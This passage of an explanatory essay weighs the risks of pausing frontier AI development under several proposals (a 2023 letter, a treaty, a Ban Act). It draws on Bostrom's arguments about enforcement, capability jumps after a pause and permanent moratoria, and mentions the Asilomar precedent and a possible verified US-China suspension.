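| The system of enforcement leads towards totalitarian rule | The treaty, and to a lesser degree the Ban Act |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps forward afterwards | The letter and the Ban Act's pause |
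| A temporary halt becomes permanent | The Statement, the treaty and the Ban Act |

Any long halt might also cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another, and it would leave the world exposed for longer to threats that advanced AI could reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

The other four come from campaigning, so they could do damage even without a pause. Campaigners might be discredited if nobody paused and nothing terrible followed. They might also draw governments' attention to AI's military value, turn some supporters violent, or provoke AI companies into shutting out safety researchers. The 2023 letter is a partial test of the danger to campaigners' reputations, since no laboratory paused and no catastrophe followed. Yet in early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would back a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing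 too, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

The leap after a pause could be large. Suppose a five-year pause stopped big training runs, but algorithms still became six times as efficient each year. A developer with the same chips could then do the equivalent of nearly 8,000 times (6⁵) as much training as before. Progress would probably be slower without big experiments, but an effective pause would still have to restrain research as well as training, or end gradually. The treaty avoids most of this danger by restricting research, but those restrictions also make it the proposal to which Bostrom's worry about totalitarian control most applies.

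Bostrom also distinguishes three kinds of pause. In one, a leading developer pauses alone and uses up its lead. This requires no new authority, so it avoids most of the dangers on his list, but none of the four proposals relies on it. Hassabis and Amodei made their support conditional on others cooperating, which suggests that companies are reluctant to pause alone.

A government could instead impose a moratorium, as the Ban Act would. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. The Ban Act looks more like the product of such a movement. Its pause would end only when the new department has its staff and rules, so a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted faster development, as Donald Trump does, could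 rush out lax rules.

An international prohibition, such as the treaty, would prevent research from moving abroad. With no exemption for armies, it would also keep governments from shifting the work into secret military projects. But if it worked everywhere, no country would be left to resume the research, so a mistaken ban could last indefinitely.

Delay could also continue without anyone choosing it. Bostrom compares facing a launch date to being a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. Even if nobody is so inconsistent, the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group may have good reasons to wait a few more decades. A treaty that expired after ten years unless renewed would make its members decide again, much as More's proactionary principle recommends. But it would also give any member that wanted to race ahead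 a date on which it could legally do so.

Scientists have ended a pause before. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year, agreed on safety measures, and resumed most of the work. That pause lasted less than a year, covered a small community of researchers, and faced little commercial opposition, so AI companies would be much harder to persuade to pause.

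Bostrom sees some promise in a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and about to build dangerous systems, neither could safely pause alone, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. The 2023 signatories wanted a similar pause, but this one would come when researchers had something close to the real system to study. It would need far less surveillance than a permanent ban, although a few months might not be enough to make the system safe.
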